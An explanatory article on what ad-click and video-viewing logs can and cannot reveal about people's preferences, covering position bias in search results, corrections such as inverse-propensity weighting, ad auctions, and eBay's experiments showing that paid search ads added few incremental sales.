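# What ad-click and viewing logs reveal about human preferences

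## What a click log records and how preferences are inferred from it

A click log is a record that a website, app or advertising system keeps of what it showed people and what they did next. A viewing log records which video a person started, how long it played and where they stopped. The term "selection log" covers both, since each pairs what a platform showed a user with what the user clicked, played or skipped. Billing advertisers by the click requires such a record. Engineers use it to build recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting engagement (clicks, likes, plays, watch time or anything else the platform counts as use). Economists read it as evidence of what people want, because each row looks like a choice among alternatives.

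A single advertising log can hold more than a billion displays, recorded while people went about their own business rather than answered a researcher's questions. But people can only click on what they are shown, and the page layout also affects what they click. How well anyone can separate the influence of people's preferences from that of presentation depends first on what the log contains.

### One row of a log

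Here is an invented row from a news app. A reader opened the app late in the evening and saw three headlines.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | u_58213 | Identifier of the account or device |
| Time | 4 March, 22:47:10 | When the app displayed the headlines |
| Items shown | A, B, C | A: a lentil soup recipe; B: a singer walks out of an interview; C: how to check your pension |
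| Positions | B = 1, A = 2, C = 3 | Order from the top of the screen |
| Item clicked | B | The headline she tapped |
| Dwell time | 38 seconds | Time between opening B and leaving it |

Real logs have similar columns. *Field-weighted Factorization Machines for Click-Through Rate Prediction in Display Advertising* (2018) lists the 15 fields on which the media company Oath trained a click predictor. They include the user's gender, age bracket and identifier, the site, the advertiser, the ad's size and position on the page, the hour and the type of device. The "user" in such a log may be only a device. In the mobile advertising log used in *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), each identifier belongs to an Android phone or tablet, and the device's owner can reset it. Dwell time is also ambiguous, because 38 seconds could mean that the reader skimmed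 the article or that she put the phone down.

The app had many other articles that evening, but the row doesn't record them. If she would most have liked a report on her local football club, nobody can learn that from this click. In practice, many options can go unshown. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes a log of banner ads that each held one to six products, with a pool of candidates up to about ten times that number. A six-product banner could therefore leave out about 54 candidates.

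The row also doesn't show why she clicked. She may follow the singer's career, her thumb may have slipped, or B may have been the only item with a photograph. This log has no column for pictures, so it records only part of her exposure, meaning which items the app showed her, where on the screen and in what form. The row also ends after 38 seconds, so it would miss any later regret, such as thinking at midnight that she should have read about her pension or gone to bed instead.

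### Impressions, click-through rates and non-clicks

An impression is one showing of an ad, headline or title to one user, so the reader's visit produced three. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. Her CTR was one in three, far above the usual rate for ads. The mobile advertising log has 1,594,831,699 impressions and 14,373,293 clicks from 30 days in autumn 2015, a CTR of about 0.90%.

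Clicks can be much rarer than that. *RARD II* (Beel, Smyth and Collins, 2018) presents two years of logs from a service that recommends related research articles. Most of the recommendations went to Sowiport, a German social-science library, and the rest to users of the reference manager JabRef. The log has 93,955,966 recommendations and 113,954 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.12%. Recommendations arrived in sets of about seven, and only 0.77% of the sets received a click. The log contains 48,879,170 different pairings of a viewed article with a recommended one, so at least 99.7% of the pairings never received a click.

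Beel and colleagues give three explanations for a set of recommendations without clicks: the user disliked everything in it, the user never noticed it, or the "user" was a web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. Only the first reflects a person's preferences, and the log doesn't record which one applies. They therefore built a second, smaller table from only the sets with at least one click, because a real person had probably looked at those. Even there, 85.48% of the 745,167 pairs have no click. These non-clicks are better evidence of dislike, though a person who clicks the first recommendation may never look at the sixth. About 94% of the pairs in the smaller table also occur only once, so the "rating" for most pairs is either 0% or 100%, based on a single showing.

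Crawlers also distorted the clicks. Until February 2017, Sowiport requested recommendations even when a crawler was reading the page. It then switched to a script that ignored crawlers, and volume fell from around 10 million recommendations a month to around 2 million. Before the switch, articles the service picked at random had a CTR between 0.1% and 0.2%, similar to articles it matched by content. In March the rate for random articles dropped to nearly zero, while the rate for content-matched articles stayed about the same. Beel and colleagues assume that crawlers had been following every link they found. Treating the earlier clicks as human would have led to the conclusion that social scientists liked random articles about as much as relevant ones.

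Content-matched recommendations were also clicked less often when they took longer to appear. Their CTR was 0.16% when they appeared within two seconds, 0.11% at five seconds and 0.06% at ten. This comparison isn't an experiment, and slow requests may have differed from fast ones in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that people had moved on before the list appeared. More data would make the CTR more precise, but it would not separate the effects of dislike, inattention, slow pages and software.

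### Criteo's public logs

Researchers outside the platforms mostly work with files that companies have released. One of the best known comes from Criteo, a company that places banner ads across the web. Criteo (2015) announced it as having more than four billion lines and taking up over one terabyte. According to Criteo's documentation, the file covers 24 days of a portion of its traffic. Each row is one displayed ad, and the first column indicates whether anyone clicked it. Of the other 39 columns, 13 contain whole numbers, mostly counts, and 26 contain categories that Criteo has replaced with scrambled codes. Criteo does not disclose what any of these 39 columns mean.

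The Criteo file suits its purpose of comparing algorithms that predict clicks, but it is a poor basis for learning about people. A researcher can use an algorithm to find that a certain code in a certain column goes with more clicks, but can't tell whether the code stands for a kind of person, a kind of shop or a size of banner. The file also doesn't give a usable CTR, because Criteo discarded clicked and unclicked rows at different rates.

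A later Criteo release, *CriteoPrivateAds* (Sebbar, Odic and colleagues, 2025), is more open. It covers 100 million ad displays over 30 days and has named columns for the user, the campaign, the website and the number of times that campaign had already reached the user that day. The user's identifier changes every day, so nobody can follow a person through the month. Besides clicks, the columns record whether the browser reached the advertiser's site, whether the person did anything there, and how many sales Criteo attributed to the ad. None of the named columns gives the ad's place on the page or the ads beside it, but most of the feature names are secret, so a hidden column might.

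This file also has far too many clicks, about 36 per 100 rows, because Criteo removed most of the unclicked ones so that models would have enough clicks to learn from. Sebbar and colleagues explain how to correct for it. When checking a model's predictions, a researcher multiplies the error on every unclicked row by

p₀(1 − p\*) / (p\*(1 − p₀)),

where p₀ is the CTR in the file and p\* is the CTR in real traffic. With p₀ = 0.36 and a real rate of 0.5%, each surviving unclicked row has to count about 112 times. The correction restores the right number of non-clicks. It has nothing to say about why they happened.

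### Revealed preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they choose among the available options. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. For example, a consumer who chooses x when y was also available, perhaps because y cost no more, reveals a preference for x over y (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom: if x is revealed preferred to y, then y should not be revealed preferred to x on another occasion.

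In Samuelson's setting the observer knows the options, because prices and income determine what the consumer could have bought. A click log shows the options only if it lists everything on the screen, and Criteo's terabyte dataset doesn't, because it records each ad separately. The inference also requires stable tastes. Someone who chooses a soup recipe over a pension article on Monday and the article over the recipe on Tuesday has formally violated the weak axiom, but she may just have no more use for the recipe. Such cases are common in news and entertainment, where having read or watched something is a good reason not to choose it again.

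Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Suppose a user always taps whatever is at the top of the screen, and the app always puts the same kind of story there. Her choices are perfectly consistent, and an economist could write down a preference that explains every one of them, even though she would have tapped anything in that slot. (How strongly position sways real users is a matter for experiments.)

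Attention causes the most trouble when inferring preferences from clicks. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that Samuelson's inference assumes the person considered every available option. In their example, a search engine user looks only at the first page of results and picks the best item there, y, although she would prefer x, which is on a later page. Similarly, a product may sell badly because people dislike it or because they haven't noticed it. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, makes the general point that ordinary choice data mix what people value with what they perceive.

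Without assumptions about attention, an analyst could explain any choice by any preference, by supposing that the person overlooked everything else. Masatlioglu and colleagues make one mild assumption that allows some inferences: removing an option nobody noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. Suppose the reader taps B when A, B and C are on the screen, but taps A once the app has removed C. Removing C changed her choice, so she must have noticed it, and she chose B over it, so she prefers B to C. This inference requires the same person to face two nearly identical menus with the same tastes. The assumption can also fail on a phone screen, because removing an unnoticed item from the top moves items below it into view.

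### Narrow, stated and considered preferences

Even if we know which options were displayed, the reader noticed them all, and the reader's tastes are stable, a click shows only that the reader preferred one displayed option to the others at that moment and in that format. In this example, the reader preferred the singer's interview to the soup and pension stories at 22:47, on a small screen, judging by the headlines.

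Suppose the app asks her the next morning what it should show more of, and she answers "personal finance". Her answer is a stated preference, meaning a preference a person reports when asked. It conflicts with her click, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what she wants, because people forget, guess, and like to give respectable answers.

Her considered preference is what she would want after reflection and with relevant information. If she knew that the interview piece had nothing in it beyond the headline, and that ten minutes on the pension page would recover an account she had lost track of, she might well want the pension article. Or she might decide that she wants a bit of gossip before bed from a news app. Neither the click nor the survey answer shows which she would choose. Whether satisfying revealed preferences makes people better off is also a long-running dispute.

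### The logit formula

To get from many clicks to numbers, analysts often use the logit model, in which the probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(u_a) / Σ_k exp(u_k).

Here u_a is the utility of option a, a score for how attractive it is, and the sum runs over every option k the person could have chosen. If there are only two headlines, and B has a utility of 1 and A has a utility of 0, then P(B) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Analysts run this calculation backwards to infer utilities from clicks. If 73 of every 100 clicks go to B, the gap in utility is ln(73/27), or about 1. Only the gap matters, since adding 5 to both utilities leaves the probabilities the same.

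Doing nothing can also count as an option, with its utility set at 0. A single ad with a CTR of 0.90% then has a utility of about −4.7. This assumes that everyone who didn't click decided not to. The log would be the same if only half the people had noticed the ad, but the click rate among those who did would be 1.8%, and the utility would rise to about −4.0.

The formula has a similar weakness with the two headlines. It yields one score per option, and that score is whatever made people click. Suppose B had a large photograph and A had none. The gap of 1 could then be a gap in taste, an effect of the photograph, or some of each. So which part of a logged choice comes from the person, and which from the display? One way to find out is to move the photograph to A and count again. If the two parts simply add up, the possible explanations predict quite different results:

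| Explanation of the gap of 1 | B's share in the original log | B's share with the photograph on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All taste | 73% | 73% |
| Half taste, half photograph | 73% | 50% |
| All photograph | 73% | 27% |

The original log fits all three rows equally well. Telling them apart requires deliberately changing the display or using evidence from outside the log, such as survey answers or later purchases.

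## Search results and search ads: how position changes clicks

People click the first result on a search page far more often than any other. This may be because the search engine has put the best result first, or because people click whatever is at the top. The position effect is the part of an item's clicks that is due to its place on the page. Measuring it requires changing the order of the results, because in an ordinary log the results the engine rates highest are already where people are most likely to click.

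### An eye-tracking study at Cornell

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, changed the order of Google's results and tracked where people looked. They first kept the normal order and had 34 Cornell undergraduates use Google to answer ten questions. Five involved finding a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five involved finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. A camera recorded the students' fixations, which are pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds when the gaze rests on one spot and people take in most of what they read. The data were usable for 29 students.

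The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first far more. Attention fell after the second result and again after the sixth or so, where most screens required scrolling. On average, the students read from top to bottom. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. About half the time, they didn't look at the result just below the one they clicked.

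For a second phase, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Human judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked. The table combines pages from the normal and swapped conditions, and "top" means the result listed first on the student's page.

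| Judges' view of the top two results | Pages | Clicked only the top one | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top one better | 64 | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Equally good | 79 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 55 |
| Second one better | 56 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Quality mattered, since the second result did much better when the judges rated it higher. But when the judges saw no difference, students chose only the top result five times as often as they chose only the second, and they still favored the top one when it was worse. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seem to have trusted Google to put the best result first. The counts are small, and the 199 pages came from no more than 22 students at one university, so the table is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

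When the order of all the results on the page was reversed, students clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and further down the list, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66. They also clicked worse results. Among clicks in the first five positions, the judges' average rank for the clicked result, where 1 is best, was 3.27 on reversed pages and 2.67 on the others. Whether a result gets clicked can therefore depend on the quality of the other results on the page.

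Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is weak evidence of whether a result is good in absolute terms, but that it can show which of two results a person preferred. If a student passes over the first two results and clicks the third, she probably read the first two and liked the third better. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. When judges in the second phase rated the web pages themselves rather than the short descriptions on the results page, the inferred preferences matched theirs 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 86.4% of the time. Swapping results or reversing their order did not significantly change the method's accuracy.

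Applying the same rule only to the last click on a page was slightly more accurate, at 83.1% in the first phase. Two other ways to interpret clicks were less reliable. Assuming that a later click is on a better result than an earlier one matched judgments of the descriptions only 46.9% of the time in the second phase. Preferring a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it scored 84.1% in the first phase, but much of that comes from Google's ordering already being good. Someone who always blindly clicked the first result would have scored 62.4%.

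### The examination model

To turn clicks into estimates of quality, engineers often use the examination model:

P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(attractive once examined).

Suppose result A is in position 1, where everyone examines it, and has a CTR of 10%. Result B is in position 3, where 40% of people examine it, and has a CTR of 6%. A's attractiveness is 10% / 1 = 10%, and B's is 6% / 0.4 = 15%. A has the higher CTR, but people who examine B are more likely to click it. If the engine swapped the two, the model predicts that B would get a CTR of 15% in position 1 and A would get 4% in position 3.

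This comparison depends heavily on the 40%. If 60% of people examined position 3, B's attractiveness would be 10%, the same as A's. We can't estimate the percentage from the log if A is always first and B always third, because "40% examine position 3 and B's attractiveness is 15%" fits the clicks exactly as well as "everyone examines position 3 and B's attractiveness is 6%".

The word "examined" is also misleading. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more, so the model can only fit their clicks by counting some distrust of the second result as not looking at it. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for combining every influence on the user into one number in this way. The number is also an average over people. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased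 Learning to Rank* (2025), Niu, Zhao and colleagues point out that users browse differently and propose estimating examination separately for different users. If B appeals mainly to patient readers who always reach position 3, dividing its clicks by 0.4 gives it too much credit.

### Randomly swapping neighbors

The most direct way to break the link between quality and position is to move results at random. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, propose a method called FairPairs that moves each result by at most one place:

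1. The search engine produces its usual ranking.
2. It divides the ranking into neighboring pairs, choosing at random between two ways of doing so: positions 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or positions 2–3, 4–5 and so on.
3. It swaps each pair with a probability of one half and shows the user the list.
4. If the user clicks the lower result of a pair, the engine records a vote for that result over the one above it.

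After many searches, the engine compares how often people click X when it's just below Y with how often they click Y when it's just below X. If X's rate is 9% and Y's is 6%, X is the better result. Both rates come from the lower position, so the disadvantage of being lower is the same for each.

Random swaps also solve a problem with the Cornell study's method. That method infers preferences from skipped results, so it can only favor a lower result over a higher one, and a program trained on those preferences could satisfy all of them by reversing the ranking. With random swaps, the inferred preference can favor either result.

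Radlinski and Joachims prove that the comparison gets the order right if two assumptions hold. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. This fails if people skip a paper because they have already read it. The second is that making a result more relevant raises its own chance of a click more than that of the result below it. This allows for people giving up when they meet a bad result.

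They tested the method for about three months on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of academic papers, recording 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They had no human ratings for these searches, so they sometimes swapped the fiftieth result with one of the top eight, reasonably assuming that the fiftieth was usually worse. People clicked the lower result of a pair significantly less often when it was the fiftieth result than when it was one of the original top five. A bad result also made people slightly less likely to click the one below it, but the effect was much smaller, as the second assumption requires.

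In the same test, users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of searches, but they clicked the result ranked fiftieth more often than that when it appeared in first or second place. The users were mostly academics looking for papers, so the position effect isn't limited to students answering a researcher's questions.

FairPairs gives users a slightly worse ranking, and only someone who controls the live search engine can run it. It produces an order rather than scores, and it directly compares only results that start out next to each other. A and B from the earlier example would never be paired, because another result sits between them. The engine would have to compare each of them with that result, or sometimes bring in results from further down, which disturbs the page more. People also choose based on the description they see, so a weak page with a misleadingly good description can still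 get more clicks.

### Weighting clicks by examination

A second remedy, inverse-propensity weighting, changes how much each click counts without changing the page. The engineer estimates the probability that a user examines each position (the "propensity"), divides each click by the propensity of its position, and trains the ranking program on the weighted clicks. With 1,000 impressions each, A has 100 clicks that count once, for a total of 100, and B has 60 clicks that each count 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times, for a total of 150. B's weighted total estimates how many clicks it would have had if everyone had examined it.

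The probabilities have to come from results that have appeared in more than one position. A search company may have shown the same page for the same query in different positions while comparing two versions of its ranking software. If the page's CTR was 8% in position 1 and 3.2% in position 3, people examined position 3 about 40% as often as position 1. This only gives a ratio, so engineers usually set the probability for position 1 to 100%. The method also works only if the page was equally useful to the people who searched in each case. If the engine moved it down for users who were less interested in it, the drop in clicks would look like a position effect.

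The main drawback of weighting is noise. If only 2% of people examine a position, each click there counts 50 times, so one accidental click can outweigh dozens of deliberate ones higher up. Engineers therefore cap the weights. If they set a minimum examination probability of 10%, for example, no click counts more than ten times, but results in rarely seen positions then get less credit than they deserve. Weighting also can't help a result that nobody examined, because it has no clicks to weight.

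### Testing the corrections on Baidu's logs

Researchers have mostly tested such corrections on simulated clicks. In a simulation, the researcher decides how position affects the simulated users, so a correction based on the same rule is likely to work. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing logs of over 1.2 billion real search sessions. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained ranking programs on about 1.8 million of these sessions, with and without corrections for position. They compared the rankings with experts' ratings of results for 6,985 queries.

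The researchers first checked that position affected clicks. Four ways of estimating the effect gave similar answers, and all showed that the chance of a user looking at a result fell steeply down the page. Correcting for this also made the programs better at predicting clicks. But it didn't consistently produce rankings that the experts would have preferred, and sometimes it made the rankings worse.

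Some of the clearest differences came from language models that Hager and colleagues trained from scratch. The researchers scored each ranking by discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when results that experts rated highly are near the top. In the table, "one at a time" means the model learned from each result separately, and "whole list" means it compared the results on a page.

| Training method | No correction | Inverse-propensity weighting | Another position correction |
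| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 7.251 | 6.296 | 7.456 |
| Whole list | 8.478 | 7.450 | 7.802 |

One of the weighted models did worse than a random order, which scores about 6.69. The choice between the two training methods mattered more than correcting for position. Hager and colleagues also found that BM25, an old formula that scores pages by how well their words match the query, beat every model they trained on clicks.

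The estimates found a large position effect, so this doesn't show that position effects are harmless. Hager and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The programs learned from results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, but the experts also rated pages from much further down, and only 12.7% of the queries with expert ratings appeared in the training logs. Experts may also disagree with users about what is worth reading. I think this matters most for anyone using clicks to study preferences, because a correction could recover exactly what attracts users and still fail a test based on expert ratings.

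Baidu's own ranking could be another cause. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses how two-tower models get worse as the search engine that collects their training clicks gets better at ranking. These models estimate the effects of position and of the item separately, then add them together. One reason they get worse is that a good engine rarely moves results around, which makes it hard to separate the two effects, as when A is always first and B always third. The paper also shows that the engine's ranking can distort the estimates in other ways when the model represents relevance incorrectly.

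*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) compares several corrections after training on 485,342 sessions from the Baidu logs, leaving out any session without a click in the top ten results. More than half of the sessions in Hager and colleagues' sample had no clicks. Excluding such sessions is reasonable for ranking results, but it removes the evidence on how often people found nothing they wanted.

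### How ad auctions mix position with demand

Search ads are more complicated, because advertisers pay for clicks and the search engine predicts those clicks before deciding where each ad goes. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, placed ads. Each advertiser bid the most it would pay for a click. A model estimated the probability of a click on each ad in each possible position, and Bing multiplied that probability by the bid to get a score. It then chose the arrangement with the highest total score, leaving out ads that scored below a minimum.

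Suppose two advertisers compete for one slot. One bids $2 for an ad with a predicted CTR of 5%, which gives a score of 0.10. The other bids $1 for an ad with a predicted CTR of 12%, which gives 0.12 and wins. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won, which is 0.10 / 0.12, or about $0.83 per click.

This makes commercial sense, but it also means that the ads in the best positions are there partly because the engine expected people to click them. Their clicks then become training data for the next round of predictions. A high CTR at the top of the page reflects the ad, the position, and whatever the engine already knew about the person searching. (A streaming homepage has a similar problem, since the service gives the most prominent places to titles it expects the user to play.)

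Bottou and colleagues used three hours of Bing traffic to examine whether a strong ad in the top position helps or hurts the ad below it. They counted clicks on the second ad in 2,000 pages where the top ad's predicted CTR was below 15% and 2,000 where it was 15% or more.

| Predicted CTR of the top ad | Second ad's CTR, all pages | Where the second ad's predicted CTR was low | Where the second ad's predicted CTR was high |
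| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad was clicked more often below a strong top ad than below a weak one. But when the pages were split by how promising the second ad was, it was clicked less often below a strong ad in both groups. The reversal happens because the second ad was promising on 25% of the pages with a strong top ad, but on only about 9% of the pages with a weak one. The most likely reason, according to Bottou and colleagues, is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. Someone searching for "cheap flights to Rome" is more likely to click either ad than someone looking up when Rome was founded.

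The table is good evidence that logs can mislead, but neither reading of it reliably shows how one ad affects another. Splitting the pages removes the influence of intent only to the extent that the second ad's predicted CTR captures it, and Bottou and colleagues warn that some unknown factor could reverse the result again. The samples are also small enough that chance could explain the differences within each group. The second ad got 92 clicks on 1,823 pages in one cell and 71 on 1,500 in the cell below it.

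An experiment would be more reliable. The search engine can randomly assign users to the old or new way of placing ads, so differences in what users want average out. Bottou and colleagues say that such experiments usually take a couple of months and that engineers must first build the complete new system. Advertisers also change their bids in response, and they're hard to split into separate groups because each auction includes several of them.

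### How ads compete for clicks

The examination model leaves out the effect of the other ads on the page. In *What Makes them Click*, Jeziorski and Segal (2010) built a model in which ads compete, and fitted it to logs from Microsoft's search-ad system. Each simulated user is unsure how relevant the ads are and chooses clicks one after another to maximize expected utility. The model estimates separate effects for ads and positions, how much users differ, and how far one ad can substitute for another. For instance, someone who has just found a suitable hotel has less reason to click a second hotel ad.

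Jeziorski and Segal estimate that users would click 40% more if each ad faced no competition, which suggests that ads are strong substitutes for one another. An ad's click-through rate therefore depends on its rivals as well as on its own appeal and position, and removing a good rival could raise that rate even if users liked the ad no more than before.

*Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2026) highlights three findings from the published version of this work. About half of searchers don't click ads in the order shown, and over half of those who click more than once go on to click an ad above one they have already clicked. An ad's click rate also depends on the ads below it. This is hard to explain with models in which people work down the list and decide on each ad as they reach it. Fershtman and Pavan explain it with a model in which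 people read the ads from top to bottom but choose when to click each one. That fits the behavior of the Cornell students, who mostly read downward but often looked at several results before choosing.

Competition between ads also means that the arrangement with the most clicks may not be the best one for users. Suppose one hotel ad usually gives people what they need, while two others look appealing but send most people back to the results. Putting the useful ad first might lead to one click per search, while putting it below the other two might lead to three. In the 2010 simulations, Jeziorski and Segal found that arranging ads to maximize clicks would raise the CTR by 10.1%, while arranging them to maximize users' welfare would raise welfare by 13.3%. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the welfare lost by maximizing clicks. Jeziorski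 and Segal also estimate that a search engine that used a sophisticated placement method but ignored competition between ads could lose up to 16% of total welfare.

The estimates had changed considerably by the time Jeziorski and Segal published the work in 2015. Removing competition between ads raised clicks by 51% rather than 40%, and the best arrangement of ads raised welfare by 27%. Choosing ads for each individual raised welfare by 69%, up from 59%. Jeziorski and Segal still concluded that ads compete strongly, but the size of the gains evidently depends on how the model is built.

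"Welfare" here also has a narrow meaning, the utility that the model infers from users' clicks. It improves on raw CTR by accounting for position and competition, but it still depends on people clicking in their own interest. It doesn't include whether they were glad they clicked, or whether the ad led to a purchase they wouldn't have made anyway. eBay later ran experiments to test whether ads led to such extra purchases.

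## Ad clicks and purchases: the eBay experiments

In 2012, eBay bid for search ads on more than 100 million keywords and combinations of keywords. When someone clicked one of these ads and bought something within 24 hours, eBay credited the sale to the ad and counted it as an attributed sale. An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without the ad. If 100 people click an ad and buy, and 95 of them would have bought anyway, the ad has 100 attributed sales and five incremental ones. A log is enough to count attributed sales, but counting incremental sales requires knowing what the same people would have done if they had never seen the ad.

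In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis measured the difference by switching off eBay's ads. All three worked at eBay's research labs, and *Econometrica* published the paper's final version in 2015.

### Ads for eBay's own name

In March 2012, eBay stopped advertising on Yahoo! and Microsoft's MSN for searches that included its name, such as "ebay shoes". Clicks on unpaid links to eBay rose as soon as the ads disappeared. Total clicks from MSN fell 5.6%, but most of that drop was seasonal. Blake and colleagues adjusted for the season using traffic from Google, where eBay was still advertising, and estimated a loss of 0.5% of all clicks, or about 1.5% of the clicks the ads had been getting. The 0.5% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 3%.

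Two later tests had similar results. When eBay stopped the same kind of ads on Google in July 2012, traffic from Google fell by 3%. The test had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the drop was seasonal. In January 2013, eBay switched the ads off in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on sales, though 16 regions are too few to detect a small one.

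Someone who searches for "ebay" is usually trying to get to eBay. The ad sits just above an unpaid link to the same site, so she clicks the ad because it's nearest, and clicks the unpaid link if the ad is missing. Her click is good evidence that she wanted to visit eBay, but she wanted that before she saw the ad. The ad affected only which link she used to get there.

### Switching off the other ads in 68 regions

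Ads on searches like "cell phone" have a better chance of changing what people do, because the person searching may not have thought of eBay. To test them, Blake and colleagues used the 210 market areas into which the ratings company Nielsen divides the United States:

1. They drew 133 areas at random as candidates.
2. They split the candidates into groups of 68 and 65, discarding several random splits in which the two groups' past sales had not moved together closely enough.
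3. They flipped a coin to decide which group would lose its ads.

eBay used a coin flip to select the group of 68 areas. For 60 days, it stopped bidding there on every keyword that didn't include its name, and kept advertising in the other 142.

Attributed sales in the 68 areas fell by more than 72%. Some remained because Google and eBay sometimes placed a shopper in the wrong area. Total sales barely changed, so attributed sales were a poor measure of what the ads achieved. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads added 0.66% to sales, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%.

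Unpaid links made up for roughly 42% of the lost ad clicks, and the other 58% or so didn't return. (The working paper reverses these shares at one point, but its discussion says that most of the lost clicks didn't come back.) Sales could still hold up because one shopper often goes back and forth between Google and eBay several times before buying, so Blake and colleagues also counted visits. For each 1% fall in visits that began with an ad, visits from unpaid search results rose by 0.5% and visits by people who went straight to eBay's site rose by 0.23%. These are percentages of different totals, so they can't be added to get the share of visits recovered, but Blake and colleagues conclude that most or all of the lost visitors reached eBay another way.

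### New and frequent customers

Although the average effect was small, the ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year, or nothing for more than a year. Among people who had bought three or more times in the year, the effect was close to zero. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by giving people new information, and regular customers already know what eBay sells. The effect did not vary consistently by product type across 378 categories.

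Regular customers accounted for most of the ad clicks and most of the sales attributed to ads. Even people who had bought more than 50 times in a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking a paid ad. An analyst who used the log to find the customers most responsive to ads would therefore have picked many of the people the ads affected least.

### The return from clicks and the return from the experiment

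Return on investment is the extra revenue from the ads minus their cost, divided by the cost. Blake and colleagues estimated it in three ways.

| Method | Estimated return |
| --- | --- |
| Relating revenue to ad spending before the test | 4,173% |
| The same, allowing for differences between regions and dates | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

The first two estimates are so high because eBay paid by the click. When more people want to buy things on eBay, more of them click its ads on the way to the site, so spending and revenue rise together even if the ads cause no extra sales. Adjusting for region and date removes some of this correlation, but not the part due to differences in what people intend to buy on a given day in a given place.

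The experimental figure comes from the 0.66% effect. If β is the proportional effect on revenue, R is revenue and S is spending on ads, then

return = β / (1 + β) × R / S − 1.

eBay's own figures were confidential, so Blake and colleagues used public estimates of $2,881 million for its US revenue and $51 million for its spending on search ads. The formula then gives about $19 million in extra revenue, or 37 cents for each dollar spent. The 95% confidence interval for the return runs from −124% to −3%, which only just excludes breaking even, and the result is sensitive to the spending figure. If eBay had spent half as much, the central estimate would be −26%. A second calculation, in the *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015), compares dollars of revenue with dollars of spending in each region, so it doesn't need the public totals. It gives 20 cents of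 revenue per dollar, a return of −80%, and also excludes breaking even.

Both calculations cover only the short term. The ads did attract new customers, and one who keeps buying for years could be worth far more than her first purchase. But eBay spent most of the money advertising to people who already knew it well, so it's hard to see how long-term benefits could make the whole campaign worth its cost.

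### Less famous companies

eBay had unusually little need for ads on its own name, because its unpaid links ranked highly and competitors' ads seldom appeared beside them. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a similar experiment by Coviello, Gneezy and Goette at Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site whose unpaid links ranked lower. When Edmunds.com stopped advertising on its own name, it lost half of the traffic that the ads had brought in. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Golden and Horton in which unpaid links replaced about 37% of paid traffic.

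Ads evidently bring some companies visitors they would otherwise lose. But these figures measure traffic, and eBay's regional test showed that a company can lose clicks without losing a measurable amount of sales.

### Who and what produces the clicks

Like regular customers, a small group of heavy clickers accounts for an outsized share of ad clicks. Comscore's *New Study Shows that Heavy Clickers Distort Reality of Display Advertising* (2008) reported that 6% of the US online population made 50% of all clicks on display ads, the banners and boxes that appear beside other content. By March 2009, only 16% of internet users clicked any display ad in a month, and 8% made 85% of the clicks, according to MediaPost's *ComScore*.

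Chance alone would produce some of this concentration. If all users were equally likely to click, and 16% clicked in a given month, the busiest 8% would still make about 54% of the clicks. The gap between 54% and the observed 85% suggests that some people are much more likely to click than others. A CTR over all users mostly describes those people's tastes. The figures are from before most browsing moved to phones, and may be quite different now.

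The other 84% may still have been influenced by ads. Benton Institute's *Natural Born Clickers* reports Comscore's claim that more than 200 studies for its clients found that display ads increased site visits, searches and sales among people who saw them, whether or not they clicked. Comscore had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but someone could plausibly see an ad for a film and buy a ticket a week later without clicking the ad.

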